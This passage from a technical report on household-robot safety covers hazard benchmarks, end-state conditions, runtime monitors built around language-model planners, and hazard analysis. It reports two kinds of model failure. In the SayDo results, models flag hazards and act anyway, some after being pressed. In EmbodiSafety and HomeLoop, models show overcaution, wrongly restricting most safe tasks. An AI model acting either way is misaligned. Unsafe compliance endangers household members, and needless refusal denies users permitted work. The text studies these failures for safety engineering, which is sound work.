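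Even then, about 37 of its plans were unsafe, roughly 23 of them (62%) because of hazards left at the end. The 62% is a share of the unsafe plans rather than of all plans, so it doesn't contradict the high scores in IS-Bench. It suggests that a planner can become good at avoiding dangerous steps and still leave the kitchen unsafe.

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) added deadlines, such as closing a tap within three steps. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 28% when the instructions stated the safety constraints and 1.3% when they did not. The models also failed at much of the ordinary housework, so these scores do not measure safety alone. Three steps could take anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes, so a robot could meet the deadline and still let the sink overflow.

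Newer models still leave hazards behind. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes. In one task, the robot has to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 trials when they answered a question or wrote a complete plan, but in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step.

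Another task is to remove the warning label from a canister of caustic soda. The models approved this in 6 of 60 chat trials and did it in 34 of 60 trials with the simulated arm. These counts include trials in which a model refused at first but agreed when the operator insisted. Across all 11 tasks, the three models with publicly available weights complied more often when controlling the robot than in chat, while the other three showed no measurable increase.

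In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. A manufacturer therefore can't assume a planner will keep pills away from a child just because it recognises them as a hazard.

In the HomeLoop simulation, some hazards keep developing after the robot stops, so a robot that leaves a pan of oil heating fails when the oil catches fire. ElMallah and colleagues tested six models on 20 tasks, and the best, Astra, passed 12 in each of two runs. No model locked up the house after the resident left, perhaps because no alarm prompted them to. The simulation pauses while a model computes its response, which makes the deadlines easier to meet than in a real home.

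All these results come from simulations or written scenes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that robot safety tests in general also concentrate on household simulators, so it remains unknown how often a robot would leave such hazards in a real home.

### End-state conditions and continuing duties

Engineers can write two kinds of requirement to address deferred hazards. An end-state condition describes how the home must be when the robot reports that it has finished, and a continuing duty is something the robot must still do afterwards. Software can check both if engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events.

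| Kind of hazard | End-state condition | Continuing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Object within reach | Blades and poisons are locked away | Return for anything an adult is still using |
| Running process | Every burner and tap the robot turned on is off | Check simmering soup every two minutes |
| Changed route | Walking routes are dry and clear | Warn people until a wet floor dries |
| Slow decay | Leftovers are in the fridge | Put away served food within two hours |
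| Missing safeguard | Every gate the robot opened is latched | Stay beside a gate that has to remain open |

Suppose the father asks the robot to clear the table after dinner, and the grandmother's weekly pill box is among the plates. She needs her next dose at nine, and the three-year-old is still in the house. *LEASH* (2026), a set of safeguards for robot planners, includes a rule to keep poisons and similar hazards out of spaces and items intended for children. That rule would keep the pills out of the toy box, but it would not stop the robot from leaving them on a dining table or sideboard that the child can reach, because neither is intended for children.

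Under the earlier rule for medicines, the robot puts the box in the locked cabinet, where the grandmother may forget it. Meeting the end-state condition therefore gives the robot a continuing duty.

The order in which the robot takes items also matters. If it needs 12 one-minute trips and takes the pill box last, the child could be alone with the box for 11 minutes.

> When the robot reports that the table is clear, the pill box shall be in the locked medicine cabinet or in the hand of an adult the household has named. The robot shall move the box before anything else. It shall check the table and the floor within 1 m of it for loose tablets.

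> If the robot locks the box away, it shall tell the grandmother where it is within five minutes and bring it to her when the next dose is due. If she has not taken it from the gripper within ten minutes, the robot shall return it to the cabinet and call another named adult. These duties end when a named adult takes the box. A new instruction or a restart shall not cancel them.

A duty needs an event that starts it, a deadline, an event that ends it, and a person who takes over if the robot cannot finish. If duties had no clear end, the robot would accumulate them until it had no time for new work.

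An end-state condition is more dependable because it still protects people when the robot's battery is flat. A robot that has to bring three doses a day and is out of action 2% of the time will miss about 22 doses a year. Engineers should therefore prefer end-state conditions where the task allows them, and have the robot warn an adult before its battery gets too low to complete a duty.

### When the hazard was there first

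A manufacturer might argue that because the grandmother, not the robot, put the pill box on the table, the robot only has to leave the home no more dangerous than it found it. IS-Bench follows a similar principle, since the robot's own actions trigger the benchmark's safety conditions.

That rule is too narrow for clearing a table. Once the plates are gone, the child can see and reach the box more easily, so the robot has increased the danger without touching the box. The robot has also replaced the adult who would otherwise have cleared the table and probably noticed the pills.

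Making the robot responsible for every hazard in the house would go too far the other way. It would have to search bedrooms and visitors' bags, and few families would want that. A reasonable boundary is the area in which the robot is working:

> The robot shall deal with any medicine, blade or poison in its work area as if the robot had put it there. If it recognises any of these elsewhere, it shall tell an adult, but it shall not search for them.

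Engineers can use this boundary to decide what to build, but it does not settle who would be legally liable for an injury. A manufacturer could still have trouble defending the robot's behaviour if its log showed that it had recognised the pills and left them there.

### When the robot tidies or warns too much

A designer worried about hazards that remain after a task could easily make the robot intervene constantly. In HomeLoop, the models took a forbidden action in 42 of the 122 failed trials and missed a required one in 16. Astra switched off the stove within about half a second of a smoke alarm, before looking at the kitchen, even when a resident was just cooking.

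Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, found a similar imbalance when they tested models on generated images of robots at work. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the existing models, wrongly restricted 49% of the safe single-image tasks but went ahead with only 4.6% of those that needed a safety response. The researchers then trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. In multi-image tasks, both models no longer went ahead when they shouldn't have, but they restricted 72% of the safe tasks.

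Unnecessary warnings make people more likely to ignore the useful ones. Suppose the robot checks 40 objects every evening and wrongly reports 5% of them as hazards. The family would get about 730 false warnings a year. If someone left pills out once a month, only about one warning in 60 would be real, and the adults would probably turn the warnings off.

Tidying can also create hazards. If the robot moves a chair out of the hallway, a grandmother may lose the support she leans on, and her brother with dementia may spend an hour looking for something the robot has put away. The robot can safely close a gate it opened, but it should usually ask before changing how someone else has arranged the home.

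Cui and colleagues allow a robot to correct a failure by itself only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and has a workable remedy. Otherwise, the robot must call a person. A robot that has knocked over the pill box could pick up the tablets, but if the child may have swallowed one, it has to call an adult at once.

> The robot shall reverse its own temporary changes without announcing them. It shall interrupt an adult only if someone could be seriously hurt within the next hour or if a continuing duty requires it. It shall report other hazards in one message at the end of the task.

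## Turning requirements into constraints checked while the robot runs

End-state conditions and continuing duties protect people only if the robot enforces them. The planner cannot do this alone, since the models in Alt's tests often flagged a hazard and went ahead anyway. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the planner's next command or the robot's state against a list of constraints and intervenes before the robot violates one. To build it, they have to rewrite each requirement as conditions that software can evaluate.

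### From an unsafe command to a context table

In the STPA of the tea robot, place(cup, low table) is unsafe when the cup holds hot tea and no adult is beside the table. John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, proposed listing such conditions in a context table. As Petzold and von Hanxleden explain in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), each column is a variable in the controller's process model, each row is a combination of values, and the analyst decides for every row whether the command would be hazardous.

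The table for place might look like this. "Within reach" means less than 90 cm above the floor or within 50 cm of an edge, as in the earlier requirement.

| Object | Location | Adult within 1 m | Hazardous to give the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Any | Doesn't matter | No |
| Drink | Out of reach | Doesn't matter | No |
| Drink | Within reach | Yes | No |
| Drink | Within reach | No | Yes |
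| Drink | Within reach | Not checked in the last second | Yes |

The five rows cover all 12 combinations of two kinds of object, two kinds of location and three states of knowledge about the adult. The case in the last row is easy to miss when the rule is written as a sentence, because people tend to treat "no adult seen" and "nobody looked" as the same thing. The columns show what information the robot needs. For example, the monitor cannot apply the rule if it has no data on a surface's height.

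According to Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, this formal approach also lets software check the results for gaps and contradictions, and it produces requirements precise enough to execute. But the analyst still has to think of the columns. This table has no column for a chair that the child could climb on, and adding one would double the combinations to 24.

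A programmer can turn the two hazardous rows into a check that runs before every command:

```
if the command is place
   and the object is a drink
   and the location is within a small child's reach
   and the robot has not seen an adult within 1 m
       of the location in the last second:
           block the command
           return the drink to the carrier
```

### "Always" and "eventually"

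This check covers a single moment, but many requirements concern order and time. Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the robot's behaviour as a sequence of states. In LTL, "always" (G, for "globally") means that a statement holds in the current state and every later one, and "eventually" (F, for "finally") means that it holds in at least one of those states.

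The prohibition on placing drinks becomes:

always (drink in gripper *and* location within reach *and* no adult confirmed → *not* place)

A continuing duty combines both operators. If the robot has opened the stair gate, it has to latch it again:

always (robot opens the gate → eventually the gate is latched)

A monitor can enforce the prohibition when the planner issues the command, but it can never detect a violation of the duty to latch the gate, because the duty has no deadline and the robot could still latch the gate later. The engineer has to add a deadline, such as "eventually within 30 seconds", or require the robot to latch the gate before it reports that the task is finished. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related language for quantities that change over time, has operators with deadlines built in.

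Specialists disagree about how to translate some requirements into constraints. Suppose it is hazardous not to return the tea to the carrier after five seconds without an answer. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that this could require the planner to give the return command at every step while that situation lasts, or only once before it ends. They use the second reading, while an earlier set of rules by Abdulkhaleq and others used the first.

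They also found that the earlier formula for late commands could reject a controller that acted immediately. Their replacement checks only the first moment when the command is due. A mistake like this is hard to notice in a page of symbols, and a monitor would enforce the wrong formula just as strictly.

Engineers can check such formulas against conventional software before it runs. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes how they model the software's behaviour and use a model checker, a program that searches the model for any sequence of states that breaks a formula. Nobody has a comparable model of a language model's behaviour, since its next command may depend on any word in its prompt. It is therefore more realistic to check its commands as they arrive.

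### A stop that spills the tea

A monitor also has to enforce numerical limits, and two sensible limits can conflict. Suppose the manufacturer sells a cheaper version of the tea robot that has no closed carrier and drives at 0.8 m/s with an open cup in its gripper.

The earlier calculation for an open cup gave a deceleration limit of about 2.45 m/s² under steady braking, or 1.2 m/s² to allow for sloshing. From 0.8 m/s, the robot stops in about 13 cm at the higher deceleration and about 26 cm at the lower one.

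If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, it travels another 24 cm before it starts to brake. The emergency braking values in this table are illustrative.

| Braking | Deceleration | Braking distance | Distance including reaction | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1.2 m/s² | 26 cm | 50 cm | Stays in the cup |
| At the steady limit | 2.45 m/s² | 13 cm | 37 cm | May slosh over the rim |
| Emergency | 4 m/s² | 8 cm | 32 cm | Spills |

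Suppose the three-year-old steps out from behind the sofa, 40 cm in front of the robot. An emergency stop leaves a gap of 8 cm but throws hot tea towards her. If the robot brakes gently, it hits her at about 0.5 m/s, and the bump will probably spill the tea as well. The emergency stop is therefore better, but no braking rule can prevent both the collision and the spill.

The robot has to slow down before it reaches the sofa. From 0.59 m/s it can stop gently within 32 cm, the same distance it needs for an emergency stop from 0.8 m/s. From the 0.3 m/s used in earlier examples, it needs about 13 cm.

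> While the robot holds an open cup, it shall not drive faster than 0.59 m/s.

This limit protects a child who stands still at least 32 cm away, but a child running at the robot needs more room, as in the calculation for ISO 13482. The closed carrier removes most of the conflict, so a monitor is a poor substitute for a safer design.

### How SMOF chooses when to intervene

A monitor that brakes only once the robot exceeds 0.59 m/s acts too late. *SMOF* (2018), by Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, presents a method for generating monitoring rules that use safety margins to act earlier. The method starts from a hazard analysis such as HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet also developed.

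The engineers rewrite each hazard as a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold, stated in terms of what the monitor can observe. Here the invariant is that the robot never holds an open cup while driving faster than 0.59 m/s. They then list the interventions available to the monitor. Some, such as braking, change the robot's state. Others, called interlocks, prevent a change, for example by locking the gripper so it can't pick anything up.

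The margin depends on how much the monitored value can worsen before an intervention takes effect. If the robot can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect the speed and apply the brakes, the robot can gain 0.1 m/s in that time. The monitor therefore has to start braking at 0.49 m/s.

| | Below 0.49 m/s | 0.49 to 0.59 m/s | Above 0.59 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup | Safe | Safe | Warning: lock the gripper |
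| Open cup | Safe | Warning: brake gently | Catastrophic |

SMOF calls any state that breaks an invariant catastrophic. The two warning states are the ones from which the robot could enter it directly, either by speeding up with a cup or by grabbing a cup at speed. (This assumes that it can't do both in the same instant.)

A synthesis program searches for combinations of interventions that block every route to the catastrophic state. It also requires the rules to be permissive, meaning that the robot can still get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. Without this second requirement, the simplest way to prevent most hazards would be to never let the robot move. For example, the program would reject a rule that brakes at 0.49 m/s whether or not the robot is holding a cup. That rule would be just as safe, but the robot could never drive fast with an empty gripper.

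Machin and colleagues report that they successfully applied the method to a mobile robot with an arm, made by the German company Kuka, that works alongside people. The hazards included the arm reaching out while the base was moving and the gripper tilting a box, which is similar to a household robot tilting a cup of tea as it carries it.

According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers have since used SMOF on an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The laboratory says the permissiveness requirement is often the reason the program finds no solution, so it has developed ways to diagnose these failures and suggest new interventions. For the tea robot, one suggestion might be a lid that the gripper can close over the cup.

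Success here means that the program found rules that satisfied both requirements in the engineers' model, not that anyone measured fewer injuries. All three robots also had known jobs in workplaces. The nearest example to a home is the robotic walking frame in *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper on safety margins. The paper also allows for hazards without a usable margin. Letting go of a cup is arguably one, because the robot has either released it or not, so the monitor has to check the conditions before the gripper opens.

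### Enforcing written rules on a language-model planner

SMOF works well for speeds and positions, but household rules also concern what objects are and where they belong, and the person who writes them may not know formal logic. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) observes that many language-model planners choose actions that are relevant and physically feasible but not necessarily safe. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate written rules into logic and enforce them on the planner.

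*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a system built around GPT-4. A person writes a rule in English, such as not picking up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. The language model translates it into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formula. As the planner works, software tracks which facts are true. If the next action would break a rule, the software blocks it, and the language model explains the problem to the planner so it can choose another action.

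The software also keeps the planner from finishing until the robot has done everything the rules require. In one example, the robot had put a book on the shelf and tried to stop, but a rule still required it to put the mail on the office table.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other ordinary object handling.

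| Method | Safe, room rules | Completed, room rules | Safe, object rules | Completed, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Monitor with unchecked translation | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Monitor with expert-checked translation | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The gap between the last two rows roughly measures translation errors. Without an expert, the robot broke a rule in 16% of runs with room rules and 6% with object rules. Wrong formulas also blocked legitimate actions, which probably explains most of the fall in completed tasks.

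In their worked example, "fish in fridge" becomes is_in(salmon, freezer), presumably because the simulator uses those names. In a real home, replacing "fridge" with "freezer" could ruin a resident's insulin by freezing it.

Tests on a real four-legged robot used up to ten rules per task. When the rules were only in its prompt, the planner was safe in 34% of runs overall and in none of the runs with more than five rules. The monitor kept every run safe. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may well follow a longer list of rules.

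The perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because Yang and colleagues took the truth of each fact in the simulation directly from the simulator, and for the real robot they assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. Their results show that the monitor enforces correct rules when it has correct facts, but not how often a robot in a living room would have correct facts.

*T3 Planner* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate instructions into signal temporal logic (STL), and annotators who knew formal methods still checked the results. This checking is practical for a manufacturer with 50 rules, but a family adding a rule at home has no one with that training. The robot could instead describe a few situations and ask the family whether the new rule should apply in each.

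A rule can also lose part of its meaning when the vocabulary lacks the terms to express it. *SENTINEL* (2025) includes a prompt for translating household safety rules into LTL that permits only ten object states, such as open, closed, on, off, clean and dirty, but not hot. A translator limited to these states can either ban all cups from the low table or lose the purpose of the rule about tea.

#### SafeGate

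*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* presents SafeGate, a system whose first stage was described in the section on STPA. SafeGate links the hazards that a language model finds to a library of hand-written templates. Ordinary software then accepts the instruction, rejects it or asks a person for more information. If it accepts, the templates supply a contract made up of invariants, which must hold throughout the task; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot. SafeGate checks the whole plan against this contract and then monitors each action.

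The researchers compared it with two systems that rely on constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, and with GPT-4o answering directly.

| System | Unsafe tasks accepted (of 100) | Safe tasks accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe tasks, which is a good result, although it is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. It did less well with ambiguous instructions, asking for clarification on only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. "Bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" is harmless if the bottle holds water but may not be otherwise, so the right response to such instructions is usually to ask for clarification.

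This comparison covers only the decision to accept an instruction. The team tested the contracts and the monitoring on a real robot but reports those results only in general terms. It also wrote the templates and used its own synthetic tasks, so other people's instructions could expose gaps. If no template fits a hazard, SafeGate asks the user to create one, which is a lot to ask of a household user.

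The paper is also only loosely tied to the safety standards. It cites clause 5.4 of ISO 13482 for psychological hazards, but in the 2014 edition that clause covers starting and restarting the robot. The researchers acknowledge that they drew on the standard's framework without using all of it. A manufacturer could not present such a system as evidence that its robot meets ISO 13482.

### When the monitor's facts are wrong

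The rule against placing drinks depends on the condition "no adult confirmed", and other rules depend on whether a child is nearby. The robot evaluates these conditions, called predicates, using cameras and a trained neural network. If the network misclassifies a tall seven-year-old as an adult, the monitor will apply the rule correctly but still let the robot put down the tea.

*Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* warns that learned models can be wrong even at 99% confidence, so a confidence threshold does not reliably catch their errors. Checking several consecutive images helps with random errors, but not when a child is hidden behind an armchair in every image.

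Engineers can add another monitor that checks the perception system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) surveys methods for doing this. For example, such a monitor might detect that a room is too dark for the camera. The monitor can also make mistakes, and the robot needs a safe action to take whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

Changing the rule so that the robot needs less information is often easier. To follow "put no drink within a small child's reach", the robot needs the height and depth of a surface, which it can measure, whereas "put no drink near a child" requires it to find the child. The engineer can also decide which way the robot should err. If it treats any unseen part of the room as containing a child, it will sometimes refuse to serve tea in an empty room, but it won't overlook a child hidden behind an armchair.

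### When rules conflict or stopping is unsafe

Two reasonable rules can be impossible to follow at the same time. Under earlier requirements, the robot must return a drink to the carrier if nobody answers within five seconds, but it must not unlock the carrier while anyone except the recipient is within 1.5 m. Suppose the cup is outside the closed carrier, the father has left the room and the child walks up. The robot will then break one of the rules whether or not it opens the carrier.

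Software can find such conflicts before the robot is sold, as long as both rules use the same terms. SMOF generates rules for one invariant at a time and then checks that the rules are consistent. Petzold and von Hanxleden assume that engineers have resolved all contradictions before they generate a behaviour model.

The software cannot decide which rule should give way. In this case neither has to, if the engineers add a third option:

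> If the robot cannot return a drink to the carrier because someone is too close, it shall hold the drink at least 1.3 m above the floor and call an adult.

A rule can also conflict with the task. Yang and colleagues gave their robot three tasks that contradicted its rules. Their system detected the contradiction and abandoned the tasks, while the planners without a monitor tried to complete them and broke the rules.

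Stopping isn't always safe either. SafeGate halts at any violation and then rejects every further action, so that the planner cannot override it. If the robot is holding hot tea when it halts, it freezes with the cup in the air, possibly at the height of a child's face, and cannot put the cup down. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall keeps them there if it stops.

A monitor therefore needs a suitable response for each situation, such as raising the cup, turning off the burner or letting the arm go limp. Engineers have to test these responses as thoroughly as the rules, because the robot will use them when something has already gone wrong.

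### Which constraints can meet a performance level

Performance level e requires a safety function to average less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. If a network misses a child in one of every 1,000 checks, and the robot relies on one such check every hour, it will average one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the limit.

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to develop safety functions.

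A design with a monitor around a planner belongs to the second group if only the monitor has to be reliable, however unpredictable the planner is. If one of the monitor's rules depends on a neural network that recognises children, that network becomes part of the safety function, and the design belongs to the first group.

The report is little help with certification there. Nemko Digital's *iso iec tr 5469*, a page from a certification company, explains that the report gives guidance rather than mandatory requirements and prepares for a later specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the project for the requirements part of TS 22440 in May 2024. Voting on a draft of another part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

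Until there are agreed requirements, engineers can sort their constraints by what the monitor has to sense.

| Constraint | What the monitor has to sense | Are conventional sensors enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive no faster than 0.59 m/s with an open cup | Wheel speed and load on the gripper | Yes, if the robot treats every load as an open cup |
| Latch the stair gate within 30 seconds | A switch on the latch | Yes, if the household fits the switch |
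| Put no drink less than 90 cm above the floor | Height of the gripper and type of object | Yes, if the robot treats every object as a drink |
| Allow an exception if an adult is within 1 m | Who is beside the table | No |

The conditions in the last column make the robot less useful. A robot that treats every object as a drink can't put toys back in a low box. The manufacturer might apply the strict rule only to objects that came out of the drinks cupboard or off the stove, but then the robot would need a reliable way to track where each object came from. Dropping the exception in the last row is simpler. The father would have to fetch his tea from the worktop, but the monitor would no longer have to distinguish him from a child.

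## What a list made at design time misses when tasks are open-ended

A runtime monitor enforces only the constraints that engineers listed before the robot entered the home. The family can then ask for things that nobody considered. Some researchers conclude that engineers cannot list the hazards of a general-purpose home robot in advance, though whether they are right depends largely on what goes on the list.

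### The argument against lists

The argument has three steps:

1. Each method finds hazards by working through a finite description of use. ISO 12100 needs the limits of the machine, FMEA the functions of its parts, HAZOP a script, and STPA a set of commands.
2. A robot that accepts any instruction has no such description, because the family adds to it with every new request.
3. Some requests will therefore create hazards that the analysis does not contain.

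In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument about hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the car industry's version of the procedure. They call the range of things such a robot might do "effectively infinite". *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* similarly objects that formal constraints catch only what an engineer thought to check.

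The third step follows only if new requests bring new kinds of hazard, rather than new cases of familiar ones. The number of instructions alone is not enough, because people can word a request in endless ways that all end with hot liquid beside a toddler, and one rule can cover them all.

### Counting the combinations in one kitchen

Suppose a kitchen contains 200 objects and 20 places to put them, and the robot has ten skills. Five people, two of them children, may each be in the room or not, which gives 32 possible groups. There are then 1,280,000 combinations of object, skill, place and group (200 × 10 × 20 × 32). An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than 50 working years. Counting pairs of objects instead of single objects raises the total to about 127 million.

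Many of these combinations are meaningless, such as pouring a chair, and most of the rest repeat one another. In the STPA example, objects fall into five classes (hot, sharp, poisonous, heavy and harmless) and locations into three. The analyst could also reduce the 32 groups to two, based on whether a vulnerable person is present without an adult who can step in. This leaves 300 rows, or 25 hours of work. A request for soup needs no new row, because the table already covers hot objects.

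Hong and colleagues saw a similar reduction when they used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They merged 1,159 initial hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. The ratio would be different for a robot, and merging can go too far. One of the 50 covers both trails in ecologically sensitive areas and trails in hazardous conditions, although the two need different remedies. The class "hot" is also too broad, since it includes both tea and burning fat, and adding water makes only the fat more dangerous.

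Open-ended tasks are a strong argument against relying on a list of cases made at design time, but a much weaker one against a list of types. A list of types can still fail if it leaves out the property that matters.

### Harmless objects that are dangerous together

Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that handles a rose and a balloon. Neither is dangerous alone, but a thorn can burst the balloon, and a toddler can choke on the pieces. More serious pairs in a kitchen include a chair that the robot leaves under an open window and a metal spoon that it puts in the microwave. Sometimes one of the pair is a person, as when the robot gives peanut butter to a visiting child with an allergy.

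An analyst could quickly check all 15 pairs of the five classes and still miss the danger of the chair, because none of the classes is for objects a child can climb on. The analyst has to add "climbable" to the list, then "opens onto a drop", and so on.

The number of combinations then grows again. Fifty properties make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Two hundred make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, as many as the single-object cases in the kitchen. Order can matter too. For example, oil spits if it goes into a wet pan, but not if the robot dries the pan first.

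### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, the "safety of the intended functionality" standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard deals mainly with incomplete requirements and technical limitations, either of which can cause dangerous behaviour under a particular triggering condition. The father's tea on the low table fits this description, because the robot has no requirement about small children and the triggering condition is a child within reach.

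*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes how the standard sorts scenarios into four classes. The examples here are for the household robot.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The robot puts a sponge in the sink. | The robot leaves hot tea within the child's reach. |
| **Unknown** | Someone asks for the cookbooks in order of colour, which no analyst considered. | Someone asks the robot to air the kitchen and line the chairs up along the wall, and one ends up under the open window. |

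The aim of ISO 21448 is to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to measure how large the class is. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that the size of the class is the number of scenarios in it, which is a poor indication of their risk. Under the standard, manufacturers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

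The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that a robot's next request will be of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of requests. If a trial collects 10,000 requests and 400 kinds occur only once, about 4% of later requests will be of new kinds. For a family that makes 30 requests a day, that is more than one a day. The estimate does not show how many of these new requests are dangerous.

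To show with 95% confidence that injuries occur less than once in a million tasks, a manufacturer needs about three million tasks without an injury. A hundred robots doing 30 tasks each a day would take 1,000 days. The result applies only to families whose requests resemble those in the trial. Car makers have an easier version of this problem because a car's function stays the same on an unfamiliar road.

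### Restricting the tasks and objects

A manufacturer can make the description finite again by limiting what the robot does. A list of permitted objects is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would allow anything its writers forgot. Thirty permitted objects make 435 pairs, which an analyst could check one by one in about 36 hours. This would identify the combination of spoon and microwave, if both are on the list. The manufacturer could add objects and tasks later, after analysing each against the existing list.

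Limiting the robot to listed objects is probably the most dependable option for a first product, but the robot would no longer do whatever the family asks. It would also have to recognise what is inside an object, because somebody may have used a listed cup to measure drain cleaner.

### Learning from incidents

ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies an earlier draft of the standard to emergency braking for pedestrians and describes how testers turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones by discovering them. A robot manufacturer could likewise update every robot after a dangerous event in one home.

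Suppose 10,000 robots each do 30 tasks a day, and a particular hazard arises once in a million tasks. It will then arise about every three days. If one occurrence in 20 injures someone, the manufacturer will get an average of 19 warnings before the first injury. With only 100 robots in use, the warnings would come almost a year apart.

The calculation is valid only if somebody notices the warnings. If a robot leaves a chair under the window and no child climbs up that day, the log shows only a completed task. The manufacturer may therefore hear about the hazard only after an injury, so this method is a poor substitute for analysis where the harm could be fatal.

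### ARGOS and rules about properties

Rules about properties, such as temperature, can cover objects that nobody listed. "Put nothing above 49°C within a small child's reach" applies to tea, soup and a dish the engineers have never heard of. Chen and colleagues' system, ARGOS, uses properties to find hazards and write safety requirements, starting from a short scenario such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing.

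In the first stage, software picks out the important terms, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks them up in a rule base written by experts. The entry for a toddler includes a height of 70 to 95 cm, fingers that fit into 5 mm gaps and a tendency to put things in the mouth. A language model then describes an accident that combines up to three such factors. The two-factor prompt requires that removing either factor would make the accident impossible, which makes hazards like the rose and balloon more likely.

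In the second stage, software retrieves relevant text from standards such as ISO 13482 and adds the robot's specifications. The model then writes a requirement and checks whether the usual remedy would create another danger. For the soup, it identified that stopping quickly could cause a spill, and limited braking to a value it called "A_safe". Chen and colleagues leave engineers to supply the number because the model tends to invent such values.

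When the task was to carry a rose and a balloon, a language model without the rule base limited the robot's speed to 0.1 m/s, which would not stop a thorn from bursting the balloon. ARGOS retrieved the thorns as a hazard and limited the force of the robot's hand instead. The force limit is closer to addressing the cause, although carrying the two on separate trips would be simpler.

The researchers expanded 48 seed scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with the same language model prompted directly and prompted to reason step by step. Three people scored a random sample of 108 scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored them.

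| Method | Rare risks: people | Rare risks: model | Use for writing requirements: people | Use for writing requirements: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 7.26 | 8.56 | 7.34 | 8.91 |
| Direct question | 6.43 | 6.24 | 6.49 | 7.21 |
| Step by step | 5.29 | 6.66 | 5.46 | 7.45 |

The model gave higher scores than people did in all but one of these comparisons. It also scored the step-by-step answers above the direct ones, while people did the opposite. The reviewers called some of the step-by-step output "correct nonsense", and one set of answers about carrying hot water described slipping six times. A developer who relied on the model's scores would have chosen the worse of the two baselines.

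People's preference for ARGOS over the direct question is less certain than the averages suggest. If each method supplied 36 scenarios, the 95% interval for the 0.83-point difference in rare risks runs from about −0.3 to 2.0. ARGOS's lead over the step-by-step version is probably too large to be due to chance.

In a separate comparison, a language model scored the finished requirements. The average was 7.38 for requirements generated with neither ISO text nor the rule base, 7.28 with retrieved ISO text only, 7.85 with the rule base only, and 7.97 with both. The judge scored so generously that differences of a tenth of a point mean little, but the ISO text clearly did not help by itself. This is unsurprising, since ISO 13482 leaves manufacturers to identify the hazards of wrong decisions themselves.

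ARGOS weakens the argument against lists but does not refute it, because its rule base is also a list made at design time. Chen and colleagues publish 22 sample entries, which make 231 pairs and 1,540 sets of three. An analyst could review all of these combinations in about 150 hours, but nobody could review every possible instruction. However, if the experts leave thorns out of the rule base, the system depends on the language model to identify them.

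The prompt also forbids the model to introduce people or objects that the seed does not mention, unless the task requires them. This keeps the scenarios realistic, but "put my tea on the low table" does not mention a child, so an analyst or the robot's sensors would have to add one first. The reviewers judged whether scenarios were plausible and useful, but nobody compared them with real accidents, so the scores do not measure how many injuries the requirements would prevent. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant for experts, not a replacement.

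### Analysing each instruction afresh

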